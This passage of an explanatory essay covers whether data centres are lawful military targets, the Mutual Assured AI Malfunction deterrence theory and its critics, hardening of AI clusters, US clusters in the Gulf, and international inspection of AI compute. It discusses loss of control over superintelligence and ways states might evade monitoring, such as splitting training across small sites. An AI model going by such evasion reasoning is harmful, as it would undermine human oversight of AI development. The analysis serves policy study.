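"Use" means what the armed forces do in a building now, and "purpose" means what they will do there in future. The building itself has to serve the armed forces. A contract between its owner and an army isn't enough, so the Pentagon's dealings with Amazon don't turn every Amazon building into a target. Storing military intelligence or running a targeting system would count, but holding the personnel records of park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers would not.

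The advantage from attacking a cluster must be concrete, so it isn't enough that the cluster once trained a military model. Once the armed forces have deployed the model elsewhere, bombing the cluster doesn't stop them from using it. An attack does give a concrete advantage if they still update the model at the site or plan to retrain it there. Just Security argues that hitting one of several sites with the same military data still gives a definite, though small, advantage.

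On the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether a site is military must presume it is civilian. The attacker doesn't have to be certain that the site is military, and how much doubt is acceptable depends on factors such as the target's value and the civilian harm a mistake would cause. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant "to identify the role" of the data centres in supporting the enemy, but the law requires an attacker to establish that role before striking.

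It isn't publicly known whether any armed force used the buildings that Iran hit. The United States generally requires cloud companies to keep its data on American soil or at its own military sites, so military storage in those buildings is unlikely. Running AI there is somewhat more plausible, because fast-moving operations benefit from nearby computers. If the sites had no military use and almost certainly never would have, the strikes were unlawful. Russia claims that the Ukrainian data centres it attacked were processing military intelligence. Under the same test, that would have to be true of each building it struck.

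#### Sites that serve civilians and armed forces together

Suppose an army uses five of the 100 racks in a data centre. Under the law of armed conflict, the whole building becomes a military objective if those racks contribute effectively to military action and disabling them would give the attacker a definite military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how the law treats the other 95 racks.

An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property is excessive compared with the military advantage. If an attacker can't hit only part of a building, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a single military object, so damage to the 95 civilian racks doesn't count as civilian harm. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's view, which is also widely accepted, the attacker must weigh that damage and look for a feasible way to avoid it, such as disabling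 the other five racks with a cyberattack.

On both views, the attacker has to consider injuries to people in and around the building, damage to neighbouring property and foreseeable indirect harm, such as harm to patients when a hospital's systems fail. Mere inconvenience doesn't count, so a day without a banking app would not make an attack unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether data itself is a legally protected object.

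The secrecy that protects a data centre from thieves makes these judgements harder. An attacker rarely knows which customers use which racks, so it can't reliably spare civilian systems. Governments that use commercial clouds therefore share some of the responsibility, and must take feasible steps to keep civilians out of danger. They can use separate military data centres, as South Korea does, or self-contained modules like those Amazon offers the Pentagon. If they have to share a building, they can at least avoid one that hosts health or banking systems. A bank would also be wise to ask whether a data centre has military customers before renting space there.

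### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect attacks on AI clusters even between countries at peace. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under this theory, each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

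The theory is about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja restate the reasoning in a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A state that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons so fast that even a nuclear power could no longer deter it. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise to use the technology peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the developer lost control of it. They would therefore want to stop the project early, and they could, because it would depend on huge clusters, poorly guarded companies and a fragile supply of chips. No state would start such a project, knowing that its rivals would stop it.

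An attacker could start by covertly sabotaging a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on what each step would mean, build clusters far from cities and let rivals see enough to avoid panic. They suggest using an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved, as the threshold.

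The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop an AI project before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack.

#### Can a rival tell what a cluster is doing?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't observe their rivals' AI progress well enough for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to work. Analysts can count buildings and cooling units in satellite images, but they can't see a better algorithm. An American analyst might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. The analyst might also miss a real breakthrough, as happened with DeepSeek. Work spread over many laboratories is harder to follow, and rapid progress leaves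 less time to check. Rivals could also mistake spying meant for reassurance for an attempt to steal technology, which could raise tension.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a rival has 40 large clusters, one of which is running a forbidden project. If analysts have a 90 percent chance of spotting it and a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, they would average 0.9 correct alarms and 1.95 false ones. About two in three alarms would be wrong, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on a data centre doing ordinary work.

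Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes measures to reduce it, such as inspections. They are right about the general danger, but threatening sabotage makes the consequences of a mistake worse, so the critics can fairly demand stronger evidence for MAIM than for ordinary spying.

#### Where is the threshold?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble meeting most of them. A threshold has to be clear, rivals must be able to monitor it, and nobody should be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing it. Fully automated AI research is a poor threshold because it comes so late. A state could also approach it by automating a little more research each month, without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

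An earlier threshold is hard to draw too, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research. MIRI also considers the plan for transparency circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer to restrict something easier to see, such as chip production or cluster size, although this would delay some of AI's benefits.

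In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threshold doesn't need to be exact. The United States hasn't defined precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet nobody has brought the grid down. However, Police1 notes that US agencies believe Chinese state-sponsored hackers have positioned themselves inside American infrastructure networks to cause disruption in a crisis, so vague threats may have deterred an attack but not preparations for one. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Other forecasters think it could take days or weeks.

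#### Would sabotage be enough, and where would it end?

Sabotage may only delay a determined state. If someone corrupts a training run, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In simulation games about an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued, but more slowly.

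A simple calculation shows why partial success may not deter anyone. Let G be the value a state puts on winning, C the cost of its project and s the chance that sabotage stops it. If giving up is worth nothing, the project is still worthwhile on average when

(1 − s)G − C > 0

so sabotage deters the state only if s is greater than 1 − C/G. If winning is worth 20 times the cost of the project, the saboteur has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time. With a 70 percent chance of success, the attacker would also need to threaten further punishment worth more than seven times the cost of the project. MIRI therefore fears that MAIM would push states towards threats against cities, armies or economies. Cautious leaders might stop sooner than the formula implies, but leaders who expect a rival to win if they stop might take more risk.

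Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND similarly object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having an enemy destroy it. They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that states could treat it as an act of war. This would stretch the law a long way, because the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A missile strike on a foreign cluster in peacetime would therefore be very hard to justify.

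Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Its proponents' better argument is that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on defences, which slows it down, and may choose less alarming research methods. If it refuses all inspections and carries on, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

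The whole debate depends on the contested premise that superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming advantage. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, and gives MAIM as an example. If the advantage is large but not overwhelming, rivals have much less reason to risk a war over superintelligence.

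### Hardening a site can calm rivals or provoke them

MAIM depends on states being able to damage rivals' clusters, which conflicts with the usual aim of data centre security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) concludes that security would have to be strong enough to keep a model away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's progress. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, and a site that reached SL5 would upset the balance between states.

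Protecting superintelligence projects from hackers and saboteurs could make war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, because milder options such as hacking and sabotage would no longer work. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models.

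Other strategists reach the opposite conclusion. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can recover quickly from an attack gives its rivals less reason to launch one, and has less reason to strike first out of fear. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war.

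Looking at particular security measures resolves part of the disagreement, because some stop thieves but do little to protect a cluster from a state that wants to destroy it.

| Measure | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on a rival state's ability to sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying weights and on outgoing data | Much harder | Little change |
| Vetting and the two-person rule | Harder | Covert sabotage is harder; missiles are unaffected |
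| Spare transformers | No change | Outages are shorter |
| Checkpoints at a second site | Easier, unless the copies are well guarded | Less progress is lost |
| Air defences or a bunker | Little change | Physical attack is harder |

The measures at the top of the table are the easiest to justify to a rival, because they also keep models away from terrorists. A bunker in a country at peace is the most likely to cause alarm, since few attackers other than states could destroy a data centre from the air. Moving servers underground needs no such justification in Ukraine, where missiles have already hit data centres.

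A company would be reckless to deliberately leave a security weakness open for foreign spies. A criminal gang might find the same weakness, and a spy who can watch a training run can probably steal the model too. If rivals need to see what a cluster is doing, it is safer to allow inspections than to leave the cluster open to intruders.

### American clusters in the Gulf

A government that regards compute as strategic has to decide how much to allow abroad. Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025 produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, according to Kahn. They included Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate as the first gigawatt of G42's campus in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf offers cheap energy and plenty of money, and American officials would rather the region bought American chips than Chinese ones.

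An American company may own the chips and the model, but an Emirati company owns the building, and the UAE controls the police, the border and the power supply. RAND found that a state can fairly easily take over a data centre on its own territory. That applies to friendly states too, though the UAE would risk its alliance with the United States by doing so. A host government could also pressure local staff, inspect equipment at customs or demand access under its own laws. Keeping the decryption keys in the United States would protect the model's weights only while the weights weren't in use.

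The host also decides what its air defences protect first, and the interceptors that could defend a data centre are also needed for airports and the desalination plants that supply drinking water. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told the Guardian that building more AI infrastructure in the Middle East may mean "missile defense on data centers". An air defence battery is itself a military objective, so placing one beside a data centre could create a legal problem by bringing a lawful target closer to the servers. A distant cluster also depends on submarine cables. Kahn counts 17 through the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement has threatened shipping.

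Export licences are the United States' main tool for imposing security terms. In 2024 the Commerce Department set up a scheme that lets approved foreign data centres receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. The department considers each applicant's physical and network security, and US officials can carry out on-site reviews. A broader rule from January 2025 would have tied large exports to detailed security standards, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The department didn't detail those requirements in its announcement, so outsiders can't compare them with RAND's security levels.

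Licence terms could cover much more than smuggling, including who employs the guards, who may repair a server, how often inspectors count the chips and which models may run on them. They could also require a wartime plan that covers who may order staff to erase the encryption keys and how those staff get out. These terms would not have stopped the drones that hit AWS, but they could keep a damaged building from becoming easy to steal from.

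The United States can enforce the terms by withholding future chips, though it can't easily recover those it has already shipped. Because chips age quickly, a host that seized a cluster would have a powerful machine for only a few years, and it would lose its supply of spare parts and newer chips. The threat of withholding chips is weak against a host that wants only something it could take in a day, such as a copy of a model's weights. It therefore makes sense to run ordinary commercial AI models in the Gulf and keep the most dangerous ones in the United States, at least until someone can show that a foreign site meets the same standard as a domestic one.

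### Inspectors in a secure data centre

States that want to limit dangerous AI without threatening to bomb each other need a way to check that everyone obeys the limits. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new agency would share AI's benefits, monitor safeguards and eventually inspect data centres. Under a companion agreement, only countries that followed the rules could import the most advanced chips. He acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if leading models stopped needing so much compute.

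*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors track chips as well as search for secret data centres, because a state can hide a building more easily than it can obtain a hundred thousand chips without going through a narrow supply chain.

| Method | What it could show | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips haven't left the site | Entry to the data halls |
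| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Chips whose secret keys nobody can extract |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether the owner's records are true | The code and data, in a data centre both sides trust |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups can't easily train a large model together | Access to the equipment, but not the code |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Violations that the hardware doesn't reveal | Staff who can talk safely |

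Most of the technical methods still need years of development. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace missing technology, so the simplest methods are available now if governments allow them. Since the interposer attacks of 2025, confidential computing looks less likely to let inspectors test a model without seeing its secrets.

Foreign inspections conflict with the security of a data centre, which depends on restricting access. An inspector would have an insider's access while working for someone else, and would bring instruments that the strictest sites ban. The layout of a hall or a label on a screen might reveal how a company connects its chips or where an attack would do the most damage. The owner could also use secrecy as an excuse to hide a violation.

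The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a plant protect secrets during some inspections by covering sensitive equipment and switching off computer screens, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concerns. A data centre could similarly leave its racks open to view and hide its software. Both countries could examine the inspectors' cameras and counters beforehand and leave them permanently on site, so that nobody carries a device in or out. An escort who understands the equipment could accompany each inspector, as they would any other visitor.

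Some security measures make inspection easier. If a company can keep a model's weights from leaving a data centre, inspectors can see how much the model is used by watching that site instead of every computer able to run it. Thiergart, the first author of the draft SL5 standard, has worked on both security and inspection.

Limiting data links can hinder both large-scale training and the theft of model weights. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. If a group produces 50,000 tokens a second at 32 bits each, its outside link needs to carry only 1.6 million bits per second. To help train a one-terabyte model, the group might have to exchange a terabyte of updates with the others repeatedly. At that speed, each exchange would take about 58 days, and a thief would need the same time to send out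 the model's weights.

The margin would shrink if engineers found ways to compress the updates or exchange them less often, and inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had added a cable. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state determined to cheat might spread a training run over many small sites, so even a data centre with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring. Inspectors also can't control a model's use by guarding one building once its developer has released the weights openly or a thief has copied them.
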